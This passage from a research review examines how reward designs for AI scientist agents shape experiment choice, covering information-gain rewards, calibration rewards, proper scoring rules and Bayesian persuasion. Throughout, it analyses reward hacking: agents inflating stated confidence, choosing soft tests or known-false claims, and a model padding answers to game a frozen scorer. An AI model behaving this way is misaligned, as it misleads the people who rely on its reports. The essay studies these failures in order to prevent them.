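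The trained models were also tested on MediQ, a simulated clinic in which the model questions a patient before choosing a diagnosis. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the share of cases in which it committed to a wrong answer fell from 36.1% to 33.4%. The larger model's accuracy hardly changed, and its share of wrong answers rose from 20.7% to 22.2%.

Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, use a separate model to help score the questions asked by the model they are training. In their method, AR-BED, a small model writes out its reasoning and then asks a question. A larger model, GPT-5, estimates how likely "yes", "no" and "maybe" would be for each of 200 listed animals. The training software computes the expected information gain from those estimates and uses it as the only reward. When the model being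 trained supplies the probabilities itself, as in ASIG, training can change how questions are scored as well as which questions the model asks.

The model trained on animals identified the target in more games than the untrained model did when the targets were new animals, plants, celebrities or countries. It solved 43% of games with new animals, although these were on the list GPT-5 used for scoring, and 41% of games with plants, which were not on the list.

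On most categories it beat both BED-LLM and ASIG. BED-LLM took about 61 times as long per game, and on some categories it did worse than the untrained model did without written reasoning. This result is far below a 37-point improvement, probably because BED-LLM depends so much on the model's own predictions. Hartmann and colleagues also found that BED-LLM did worse than no method in one of their four settings.

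The comparison with ASIG is less clear, because Kriz and colleagues ran it without its game reward and trained it to ask questions without reasoning first. They also trained a version of AR-BED without reasoning, which is a fairer comparison. That version did better than the untrained model with animals, celebrities and countries but worse with plants, while ASIG did not improve on the untrained model. So the outside scorer seems to help, and training the reasoning seems to help the skill carry over to new subjects.

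For the medical test, Kriz and colleagues trained a separate model on a version of Twenty Questions with diseases as the targets. On MediQ, the model asked five questions per case. GPT-5 played the patient, and another copy of GPT-5 chose the diagnosis from the answers. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% in dermatology cases with diagnoses not on the training list, and from 84.8% to 90.2% in specialties left out of training. These gains are encouraging, but they amount to four more correct diagnoses in 95 cases and five more in 92, from a single training run, so they could easily be partly luck.

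### Rewarding belief in the true answer

The reward can also depend on the correct answer, if the developer knows it. Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler (2016), in *Towards Information-Seeking Agents*, rewarded an agent for each question according to how much the answer improved its predictions about a partly hidden image. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, do something similar with language models and call it ΔBelief-RL. After each turn of Twenty Questions, the software reads off the probability b that the model gives to the true target. The reward for the turn is based on the change in its logarithm:

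ΔBelief = log b(after) − log b(before)

If the target is a horse and the model's probability for "horse" rises from 0.01 to 0.04, ΔBelief is log 4, or 1.39. The model gets no reward for becoming more confident in "zebra". This makes ΔBelief-RL safer than a pure confidence reward, but a developer can use it only on questions with known answers.

The full reward adds a bonus for winning and penalties for repeated questions and long games. Training with it raised the share of games a 4-billion-parameter model solved from 13% to 34%, compared with 24% for a method that trained on the outcome without the belief reward. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model without this training, solved 14%.

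Auzina and colleagues count a fall in b as zero instead of subtracting it, because training worked best that way. Otherwise, the changes would add up to the total change over the game. Under this rule, a model whose probability fell from 0.04 to 0.01 and then recovered would earn 1.39 despite ending where it began. The penalty for long games makes such detours less attractive, and the belief reward worked best with a small weight. Hartmann and colleagues object that a change in one probability may not reflect a real gain in information.

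### Hypotheses missing from the list

Expected information gain counts only what an experiment reveals about the hypotheses on a list. An experiment scores zero if all the listed hypotheses predict the same result, even if the actual result could show that they are all false. This limitation dates back to the first robot scientists. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how Adam represented competing hypotheses in logic, selected experiments to discriminate among them, and revised their probabilities.

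Kriz and colleagues produced this failure on purpose. They trained one model with a list of 100 varied animals and another with a list of 100 mammals, then asked both to identify animals of any kind. "Is it a mammal?" is an excellent opening question in that game, but it brought the second model almost no reward in training because the answer was yes for every animal on its list. The second model solved 17% of games and the first solved 41%. The second did worse than even the untrained model on animals that weren't mammals, and worse than the first model on mammals. Its practice games also had only mammals as targets, so some of the damage may come from narrow practice rather than the reward.

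The chemist could make the same mistake. Suppose the enzyme produces a coloured dye, and the assay gives a positive when the colour is faint. A compound that bleaches the dye would also give a positive, whether or not it affects the enzyme. To test for bleaching, the chemist could add the compound to the dye with no enzyme present. If the only hypotheses are "it blocks the enzyme" and "it does nothing", both predict that the colour will stay, so the control is expected to provide 0 bits of information. If the chemist gives bleaching a probability of 0.1 and reduces the other two probabilities in proportion, the control is expected to provide 0.47 bits, nearly as much as the 0.53 expected from the severe test.

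A control can also look worthless because its benefit comes later. In another experiment by Kriz and colleagues, a model had to identify one of 32 diseases. Only eight of the 24 disease tests worked in any given game, and a further test showed which eight but gave no information about the disease. A model rewarded for the immediate gain of each test ignored this further test, while a model rewarded for the gain over two steps learned to use it first. After five tests, the first model's results allowed a correct diagnosis in 30% of cases and the second model's in 75%. Rewarding gains over more steps wouldn't make the dye control look useful, though, because bleaching has no probability at any stage on the chemist's original list.

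A reward based on the real target and the actual answer can give credit for exposing a bad list. Kriz and colleagues also tried a reward of this kind. They divided the answer's probability for the real target by its probability under the list, then took the logarithm. If the list left a 1% chance of a "no" to "Is it a mammal?" and the target was an eagle, the question would earn 6.6 bits. They prove that when the targets differ from what the list assumes, this reward equals the information gain plus a bonus for answers that the list predicts badly. However, the reward is noisier, and it also requires knowing the truth. In a comparison where the list was broad enough, the model solved fewer animal games with this reward than with the expected gain (34% against 43%), but more celebrity games (23% against 17%).

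The likelihoods can be wrong even if the list is complete. Suppose the agent believes that the soft test catches nine duds in ten, when it really catches two. It would then be about 93% sure after either result but right only 65% of the time. Its average confidence reward would be 0.93, compared with 0.90 for a severe test that it understood correctly. This is the clearest way for a confidence reward to favour soft tests without dishonest reporting.

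Expected information gain assumes that the model of possible outcomes is true. *BoxingGym* (2025), a benchmark that uses it to rate experiments chosen by language models, acknowledges that this is generally false, and avoids the problem by generating its data from known models. Rainforth and colleagues warn of "serious pathologies" when no setting of the model matches reality, particularly when each experiment depends on the results of the last. According to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), a wrong model can favour experiments that look highly informative but turn out not to be. The paper proposes choosing the experiment that does best under the worst distortion of the model within a set limit.

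Other remedies change how the experimenter learns from results. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the likelihood with a loss function that is less sensitive to bad assumptions. The resulting designs did about as well as standard ones when the model was right and tended to do better when it was wrong. The survey *Optimal experimental design* (2024) describes a proposal by Overstall and McGree to use one model to analyse the data and another to simulate what the experiment might produce. The second model could include possibilities that the first leaves out.

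Most of these methods protect the experimenter from a wrong model without trying to detect that it is wrong. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) proposes a separate criterion, expected discriminatory information, that measures how well an experiment can detect this. By that criterion, the dye control could be worth running even when the chemist's hypotheses don't include bleaching, as long as the chemist allows that something about the assay might be wrong.

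## What happens when the agent reports the confidence it is rewarded for?

The confidence reward favoured the severe test because the reward grew with the chemist's accurate posterior. But a grader usually can't see an agent's beliefs, only the number the agent chooses to report in its write-up.

Suppose the soft test comes back positive, so the accurate probability that the compound blocks the enzyme is 0.64. If the reward equals the confidence the agent reports, an honest report earns 0.64 and a report of 0.99 earns 0.99. The agent can therefore earn more by exaggerating, without learning anything more about the compound.

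Another reward looks similar but depends on the probability the agent gave to the true answer, as in ΔBelief-RL, so the developer has to know that answer. An agent that declares a 0.99 probability that the compound blocks the enzyme gets credit for 0.99 if it does and 0.01 if it doesn't.

Using that probability directly as the reward still doesn't make honesty pay. An honest 0.64 would earn 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or 0.54 on average, while a declared 0.99 would earn 0.64. Taking the logarithm solves the problem, because it makes a confident mistake far more expensive:

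Declaring 0.64: 0.64 × ln 0.64 + 0.36 × ln 0.36 = −0.65

Declaring 0.99: 0.64 × ln 0.99 + 0.36 × ln 0.01 = −1.66

Zero is the best possible score, so the honest report now does much better.

### Proper scoring rules

The log score is a proper scoring rule, which means that an agent expects its best score when the probability it states matches its real belief. If the agent believes p and declares c, it expects a score of p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c). The slope in c is p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is positive when c is below p, zero when they are equal, and negative when c is above p. So the expected score is highest when the agent declares p.

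The Brier score is another proper scoring rule. It is minus the squared gap between the declared probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it's false. Its average works out as:

−p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the second term depends on what the agent declares, and it is zero when c equals p. After the positive soft test, declaring 0.64 earns −0.23 on average and declaring 0.99 earns −0.35. The Brier score's penalty is milder than the log score's, since even a completely confident mistake loses only 1.

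### Choosing a test when the report is free

The next table compares an honest agent with one that always reports a confidence of 0.99 in whichever answer it favours. The figures are averages over the possible results.

| | Declared certainty, honest | Declared certainty, always 0.99 | Log score, honest | Log score, always 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.60 | 0.99 | −0.67 | −1.85 |
| Soft test | 0.65 | 0.99 | −0.65 | −1.62 |
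| Severe test | 0.90 | 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.47 |

Once the agent can report 0.99 confidence after any result, it earns no more reward for a severe test than for a soft one, and no more for either than for running no test. Its choice then depends on expense and convenience. If the soft test takes an hour and the severe one a month, even a small penalty for time will lead the agent to choose the soft test, or no test if the rules allow it.

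The agent is indifferent to refutation but does not yet avoid it. A negative result doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because it can just as easily report that it is 99% sure the compound doesn't work. If the severe test became the quicker one, the agent would switch to it, whereas an agent that was avoiding refutation would stay with the soft test.

With the log score, the severe test earns the highest expected reward whether or not the agent reports honestly. An honest agent expects to score 0.51 bits more with the severe test than with no test, which is exactly the test's expected information gain.

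An agent rewarded for the confidence it reports will probably learn to exaggerate before it learns to test severely, because changing a number in a write-up is much easier than learning to design experiments. But the agent may report honestly at first, and while it does, the reward still favours severe tests, so training could in principle teach it to test severely first.

### Rewarding certainty in language models

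In the main studies of certainty rewards, models answer questions, mostly in mathematics and programming, and never choose an experiment. These studies can show whether such rewards make an agent overconfident, but not which experiments an overconfident agent would run.

Most of these studies reward the certainty in a model's internal probabilities, rather than a number it writes down. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards that don't use the correct answer. Four are based on these probabilities, and one is based on agreement between attempts.

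| Reward | What earns more | How long training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities that are far from equal | Slow decline |
| Majority voting | Giving the most common answer among several attempts | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy over the possible next tokens | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
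| Probability | High probability of the whole response | Very short answers |

The last two kinds of failure follow from how the score is calculated. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so a response of ten tokens at 0.9 each scores 0.35, and one of twenty scores 0.12. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage for short answers, but the model can then raise its average by repeating predictable text.

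He and colleagues prove that majority voting sharpens the preferences a model starts with. Suppose a share p of the model's attempts give the most common answer, and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The best update for that reward gives:

new share = p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

If β is 1 and the leading answer's share starts at 40%, three full updates raise it to 64%, 83% and 93%. The formula is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Real training steps complete only part of a full update, and the proof assumes that the same answer keeps the largest share and that every step makes some progress toward the full update. In a check on four mathematics problems, the leading answer's share started between 7% and 15% and rose to more than 98% in 50 steps.

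He and colleagues only sketch a proof for the certainty rewards. The sketch assumes that more probable responses always receive higher rewards. That isn't true of self-certainty, so they argue for that case separately and less formally.

Their experiments fit the theory. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems. With majority voting, its accuracy at first matched or exceeded that of a model trained with the correct answers. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Training ended in decline in nearly every setting they tried, across all five rewards. The most stable combination lasted only about 1,000 steps before collapsing.

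They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy. In 22 cases, training only increased its confidence in the answer it already preferred. In two others its answer changed from wrong to right, and in one it changed from right to wrong. An AI scientist trained this way might likewise become more confident in whichever hypothesis it favoured at the start.

Within 600 steps, majority voting caused collapse when the training set had 512 or more problems, but not when it had 32 or 128. Training on 32 problems improved accuracy on other problems even when the most common answer to the training problems was nearly always wrong. He et al. suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally.

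### Certainty as a target and as a weight

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, had more success with self-certainty as the reward. Their method, Intuitor, uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each question several times. Before each update, GRPO subtracts the average reward for all attempts at a question from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Self-certainty therefore only weights the attempts relative to one another.

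With this method, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 63.6% when the reward used correct answers. On a programming benchmark, the method raised the model's score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on correct answers to mathematics problems gave no improvement.

When Zhao and colleagues instead maximised self-certainty directly, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed. The direct method can adjust the model's probabilities until they look certain, while the weighted method can act only through the responses the model writes, and it compares each one only with other attempts at the same question.

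The weighted method also failed in one run, where a frozen copy of the original model measured the certainty. After about 100 updates, the trained model learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer, and its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scorer changed along with the model. An outside scorer, such as the one AR-BED uses to rate questions, is therefore not necessarily safe from manipulation.

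Intuitor may be stable partly because its training was short. One pass through its 7,500 problems, at 128 per update, takes fewer than 60 updates. He et al. also found that the self-certainty reward remained effective for a full pass through their data before declining.

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four certainty rewards on 6,753 programming problems and saw a faster collapse. They compared the certainty rewards with a reward for programs that passed external tests.

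| | Early in training | Certainty rewards, step 100 | Correctness reward, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Trajectory entropy | 1.05 | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6 to 36.2 | 24.5 |

The models became more certain and did much less reasoning. One of the four rewards briefly brought accuracy to 16.6%, above the 15.4% that the correctness reward reached at step 100, but accuracy then levelled off or declined under all four. The accuracy of the model trained on self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Jin and colleagues found that certainty rose for right and wrong programs alike, so it became less useful for telling them apart.

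The damage was also hard to undo. Jin and colleagues took models trained on self-certainty and trained them for 40 more steps with the correctness reward. A model switched after 50 steps of self-certainty training reached 15.1%, but one switched after 105 steps reached only 12.0%.

### Overconfidence from rewarding correct answers

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that rewarding only correct answers can also cause overconfidence. They used GRPO to train a model with 8 billion parameters, and measured its confidence on a set of competition mathematics problems from the probabilities it assigned to its responses. Training raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, but the trained model solved only 42.5% of the problems. Across five mathematics benchmarks, a measure of how far confidence exceeded accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

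Ma and colleagues explain that, without some counterweight, the best policy for this reward can put all its probability on a single correct response. The model may then be just as decisive on unfamiliar questions where its preferred response is wrong. The reward also gives no credit for admitting doubt. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that the reward encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain.

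The results for the model's stated confidence were more mixed. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.435 to 0.372, probably because accuracy had improved. But the probability that the model stated more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one fell from 0.61 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

### How well calibration rewards work

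One remedy is to add a proper scoring rule to the correctness reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the formula for a widely used version, RLCR:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. If the model has a chance p of being right and reports p as its confidence, its average reward is p², so it does best by being honest and right as often as possible.

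The first term is essential. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, also trained models with the Brier score or the log score alone. These models could get a nearly perfect score by giving an answer they knew to be wrong and reporting almost no confidence in it. One model's accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on every dataset. A proper scoring rule makes the report honest, but it doesn't stop the agent from choosing an easy claim to report on. An AI scientist that picked its own hypotheses could likewise score well by choosing one it already knew to be false and reporting almost no confidence in it.

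Doubling the Brier term brought back some of this behaviour. The average reward for an honest attempt becomes 2p² − p, which is negative whenever the model is less than 50% likely to be right, so a deliberate mistake earns more reward on hard questions. On one reading task, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy questions, but by more than half on hard ones, from 21.0% to 9.6%. With the ordinary Brier term, accuracy on every dataset stayed within about two percentage points of its level under the correctness-only reward, and the model was well calibrated on the mathematics problems that Tan and colleagues plotted.

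Ma and colleagues compared RLCR with their own method, DCPO, which rewards the reasoning only for correctness and the stated confidence only for calibration.

| Training, with stated confidence | Average accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR removed most of the calibration error but could reduce accuracy, which fell from 40.0% to 32.8% on one competition set. The loss looks larger compared with a model trained for correctness that doesn't have to state its confidence, which averaged 60.4%. DCPO avoided the loss, even though its calibration reward is not a proper scoring rule. The reward uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy. If accuracy were measured on a single outcome, a model would maximise this reward by claiming certainty whenever its chance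 of being right was above one half. Ma and colleagues reduce this problem by including the success rate over several attempts in the target.

A proper scoring rule can also fail because of how the training software processes the scores. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that GRPO made models highly overconfident about chance outcomes even with a log score, while two other training methods left them well calibrated. It attributes this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose the chemist's soft test is positive, and the model declares 0.64 in one attempt and 0.99 in another. The second attempt scores slightly higher 64% of the time and much lower 36% of the time. With only two attempts, dividing by the standard deviation makes every win and loss the same size, so training moves the model towards 0.99, which wins more often.

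The same step can also push confidence too low. In *CONFCLIP*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) multiplied a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones by the model's own confidence. On hard questions, where most attempts were wrong, the least confident wrong answers scored above the average attempt, so training made them more likely. The model soon produced only wrong answers, with very low confidence. Limiting how much confidence could change the reward prevented this collapse.

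Calibration training also has little effect on confidence values the model never produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* notes that this training uses only the values that appear in the model's own attempts. A model that nearly always states 0.95 will seldom produce 0.64, so training will seldom reinforce it, even when it would have scored better. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence clusters on a few values shared by right and wrong answers, even after training meant to correct this.

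*Uncalibrated Reasoning* describes the experiment closest to scientific work among these, in which models were trained to predict the results of noisy biological experiments. Reinforcement learning could produce well-calibrated predictions for experiments left out of training. But the written reasoning behind those predictions didn't necessarily treat uncertainty rigorously, so a grader who read only the reasoning could still misjudge how much the model knew.

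## Which experiments does a reward for supporting a hypothesis favour?

An agent that cannot exaggerate its results can still choose its experiments. Suppose software sends the raw result of the chemist's test directly to the grader. The crudest support reward gives one point for a positive result and nothing for a negative one. The soft test then earns 0.89 points on average and the severe test 0.58. A kit that always gave a positive result would earn one point every time.

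A more careful developer would give the reward only when the result convinces a reader who knows how the test works, such as a regulator, a journal editor or the grader itself. The agent then needs an experiment that often comes out positive and is still convincing when it does. Economists call this problem Bayesian persuasion, and Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out its general solution in *Bayesian Persuasion*.

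### A prosecutor who cannot lie

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order and whom to question, but must report everything the investigation finds. The judge also knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

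Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 defendants in 100. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each of these 60 defendants is guilty with probability 0.5, which is just enough to convict. So the judge convicts all 60, despite applying Bayes' rule correctly and knowing that only 30 are guilty.

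Conservation of expected evidence still holds, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. It fixes the judge's average belief but does not determine how often that belief is high enough to convict.

The prosecutor has no reason to let a guilty defendant go, because that would lose a conviction and make the remaining evidence less convincing. If the evidence left the judge more than 50% sure of guilt, the prosecutor could loosen the investigation a little and get a few more innocent people convicted. The judge therefore gains nothing from the investigation. The verdict is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if the judge had acquitted everyone.

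The same reasoning works for any prior p and any bar b above it:

share of false hypotheses that pass = p(1 − b) ÷ (b(1 − p))

chance of convincing the reader = p ÷ b

The second formula is the same ceiling that applied to stopping at a convenient moment, so a cleverly designed test can't beat it either.

### Reading the best experiment off a graph

Kamenica and Gentzkow show how to find the experiment with the highest average reward, for any reward that depends on the reader's belief. They plot the reward against the belief. An experiment can lead to several posteriors, which average to the prior. If there are two, the experiment's average reward is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining their points on the graph. The best experiment is the one whose line is highest there.

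A string stretched tightly over the top of the graph gives that height, and the curve it makes is called the concave closure. The prosecutor's graph is a step, with a reward of 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs at or above 0.5. The string rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, then runs flat. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6, which is the prosecutor's conviction rate. The two ends of the sloping part, 0 and 0.5, are the beliefs that the best investigation produces.

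With the V-shaped confidence reward, the string touches the graph only at the two ends, so the best experiment reveals the truth. By contrast, a support reward that rises quickly and then flattens can favour soft tests, even though it is smooth and has no bar. If the reward equals the square root of the posterior, for example, the chemist expects 0.77 from the soft test, 0.72 from the severe one, and slightly more than either from running no test.

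### What a higher bar does

The chemist has only two tests to choose from. If the reader's bar is 0.62, a positive result from the soft test raises the probability to 0.64, which is enough. The soft test therefore succeeds 89 times in 100, against 58 for the severe test. If the bar is 0.9, a single run of the soft test cannot succeed, while the severe test succeeds 58 times in 100. The best choice switches from the soft test to the severe test once the bar passes 0.64.

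A chemist who could design any test at all would make it more severe as the bar rose:

| Reader's bar | Share of duds the best possible test lets through | Its chance of convincing the reader | Better of the chemist's two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 92% | 97% | Soft (89%) |
| 0.75 | 50% | 80% | Severe (58%) |
| 0.90 | 17% | 67% | Severe (58%) |
| 0.99 | 1.5% | 61% | Neither |

All 60 blockers pass the best possible test in every row. The higher bars remove only duds.

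The bar has this effect only if it is above the prior. If the reader already accepts the claim, the chemist does best by running no test, as does an agent that has already passed its confidence threshold. This kind of reward therefore leads to the least testing of claims that everyone finds plausible.

An unpredictable bar can also favour severe tests. Suppose it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The chemist then convinces the reader 50% of the time with the severe test, 25% with the soft test, and 20% with no test. But if the bar were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of success would equal the posterior, and the chemist would again have no preference.

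A bar applies to all the evidence the reader sees, so a chemist can reach it with several weak tests instead of one strong one. If the errors in separate runs are independent, eleven positives in a row from the soft test would raise the probability above 0.9. *Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments* (Ni, Shen and Tang, 2023) studies persuaders who have a limited set of experiments and choose each one in light of earlier results. It shows that such a sequence can sometimes do as well as the best possible single experiment. At a bar of 0.9, repeating the chemist's severe test until positives outnumber negatives by one gets 64.4 compounds in 100 to the bar, close to the limit of 66.7.

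### Readers who misjudge the test

So far, the reader has known how likely each test is to pass a dud. Suppose instead that the reader treats every result as if it came from the severe test. After a positive the reader's belief is 0.93, and after a negative it is 0.14. If the chemist actually runs the soft test, the reader's average belief is:

0.89 × 0.93 + 0.11 × 0.14 = 0.84

The reader's average belief has risen from 0.60 to 0.84 without any false report. Conservation of expected evidence doesn't prevent this because the reader is using the wrong likelihoods. A reward equal to the reader's belief used to favour neither test, but now the soft test yields 0.24 more on average.

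This mistake creates a stronger incentive than a low bar does. The soft test can earn the reward at any bar up to 0.93 with this reader, but only up to 0.64 with an accurate one. At a bar of 0.9, it persuades this reader 89 times in 100, while no experiment could persuade an accurate reader more than 67 times. The reader would expect about 6 of those 89 compounds to be duds, but 32 are.

Kamenica and Gentzkow suspect that real readers make mistakes of this kind. In another of their examples, a lobbyist commissions a study to influence a politician, who adjusts a policy gradually as the evidence changes. If the politician is rational, the lobbyist should commission either a study that reveals the whole truth or no study at all. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry more than independent ones do. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended readers may not be fully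 rational, although the funders may also be able to distort results afterwards or have different aims from the lobbyist in the example.

*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) applies similar ideas to randomised trials. In one of its models, a researcher wants an evaluator to approve a treatment and can run a trial in either Milan or Copenhagen. The researcher secretly knows whether the treatment works in one of the two cities, and runs the trial there if it does and in the other city if it doesn't. The trial accurately measures whether the treatment works in the chosen city, but it is a weak test of whether the treatment works in general.

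They cite evidence that real trials have this problem. In 111 trials of an energy-saving programme in the United States, the first sites showed larger effects than later ones. Researchers can also bias which patients receive the treatment. Some have held sealed envelopes up to the light to see which group the next patient would join. Reported effects were about 40% larger in trials that concealed this information poorly than in properly randomised trials.

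Degan, Li and Xie (2019) turned the two-city model into a laboratory game in a paper also called *Persuasion Bias in Science*. Each of two bins holds 50 balls, which are all red or all blue with equal probability. Each red ball adds one point to the value of a project. The researcher privately sees the colour in one bin, then chooses which bin to show the evaluator. The evaluator can give up a fixed number of points to carry out the project. The researcher always wants the project to go ahead.

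If the researcher chose a bin at random and it was red, the project would be worth 75 points on average. A researcher who knows the colour of one bin can show that bin if it is red and the other bin if not, which produces a red result in three cases out of four. Both bins are red in only one of those three cases, so the project is worth 67 points on average. An evaluator who has to give up 70 points to accept the project should therefore accept a red result from an uninformed researcher and reject one from an informed researcher.

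Researchers followed the manipulative strategy 83.9% of the time. When the project cost 70 points, evaluators should have rejected every red result from informed researchers, but they accepted 46%. They had accepted 51% from uninformed researchers. Evaluators who faced a computer that always used the manipulative strategy also accepted 46%. These figures suggest that readers discount selected evidence far too little. But evaluators had also rejected half of the red results they should have accepted, so some may have found the decision difficult. The human part of the experiment had only 18 researchers and 18 evaluators.

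Theory predicts that, with rational evaluators, manipulation would hurt the researchers when the project cost 10 or 70 points, but in the experiment by Degan and colleagues it helped them at every cost tested. The predicted loss at 70 points is what Di Tillio and colleagues call a credibility crisis. A demanding evaluator who expects manipulation rejects every treatment, good or bad, and both sides would be better off if researchers could not obtain the private information. But if the evaluator starts to trust researchers again, the researchers are again tempted to manipulate the trial.

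Manipulation can sometimes improve evidence. In another of Di Tillio and colleagues' models, the researcher knows how healthy one patient is and tries to give the treatment to a healthier one. This can help a demanding evaluator because the treated patients are then more alike at the start, which makes a real benefit easier to see.

### Experiments the reader never sees

A reader may know exactly how a reported test works but not how many other tests the agent ran. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) study a sender who experiments in private and can choose which results to reveal but cannot invent any. The reader doesn't know how many experiments the sender was able to run.

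In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the buyer wants to be at least 75% sure that it is good. If the seller can run only one test, in public, the seller's best choice is a test that always passes a good product and passes a bad one with probability 1/3. Suppose instead that the seller can run the test a random number of times, averaging two, and shows the buyer one positive result if there is any. With the same test, a bad product would have more than a 1/3 chance of passing at least once, so a positive result would no longer convince the buyer. The seller has to use a test that passes a bad product with probability only 1/5, which brings its chance of passing at least once across all the hidden runs back to 1/3.

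The seller therefore persuades the buyer just as often as with one public test, and the buyer's beliefs are accurate. This result depends on the buyer expecting the hidden runs. A buyer who didn't would put the probability that the product is good at 0.83 instead of 0.75. The published test is stricter than before, but the whole procedure is no more severe. An inspector who looked only at the published test would miss this, so Mayo and Spanos's rule that severity belongs to the procedure matters here.

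*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who runs a public experiment and may then run more in secret. If the reader knows the maximum number of secret experiments, the sender can prove that nothing is hidden by running that many uninformative ones and disclosing them all. If the reader doesn't know the maximum, the ability to run secret experiments may leave the sender worse off. For example, suppose a paper can be rejected, published in a minor journal or published in a major one. An author whose result is just strong enough for the minor journal will want to try another experiment and publish it only if it succeeds. Readers who expect this will wonder why the author has no stronger result.

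This suspicion can leave the author worse off than a researcher who could promise to stop after the first experiment. The problem doesn't arise when the reader has a single bar for accepting the claim and the author uses the prosecutor's kind of test. The reader then accepts the claim after a positive result and is certain it is false after a negative one, so more experiments can't help the author. Secret experiments are common enough in medicine to worry about. Dai and colleagues cite a survey of 4,209 trials whose results were due in 2018 and 2019, of which only 40.9% reported them within the required year.

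### When persuaders choose severe tests

An agent often has private evidence, perhaps from a pilot study, before it chooses a test. Suppose one chemist privately gives their compound a probability of 0.9 and another gives theirs 0.3. Switching from the soft test to the severe one lowers the first chemist's chance of a positive from 0.94 to 0.82, and the second's from 0.85 to 0.34. The confident chemist risks much less by switching, so choosing the severe test can show confidence to a reader who understands this, even before the result comes in.

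Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, examines whether this still works when experiments cost money. The answer depends on whether good news or bad news costs more to obtain. A drug company may have to pay for other treatment when a patient in its trial doesn't recover, which makes bad news more expensive. When bad news costs more, every sender except the least optimistic chooses a more informative experiment than it would if its private evidence were public, because a weaker one would be too easy for less optimistic senders to copy.

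The effect can reverse if good news costs much more than bad. In one of Jiang's examples, a start-up pays its engineers a bonus for each feature that works. Confident senders expect more good news, so they expect an informative experiment to cost them more. Senders with different evidence may then all choose the same experiment, which can be less informative than the one a sender with no private evidence would choose. An AI scientist would have the same problem if confirming a result took many expensive runs while abandoning a hypothesis cost little.

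The reader can also demand severe tests by setting the standard of evidence in advance. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that gathers evidence bit by bit and a regulator who approves or rejects its product. If the company can make one take-it-or-leave-it request, it stops testing as soon as the evidence is just strong enough for the regulator to accept. As research becomes free and delay harmless, the outcome approaches the prosecutor's, in which every good product passes along with too many bad ones. If the regulator can commit to a stricter standard before research begins, the company keeps testing until it is clear whether the product is good.

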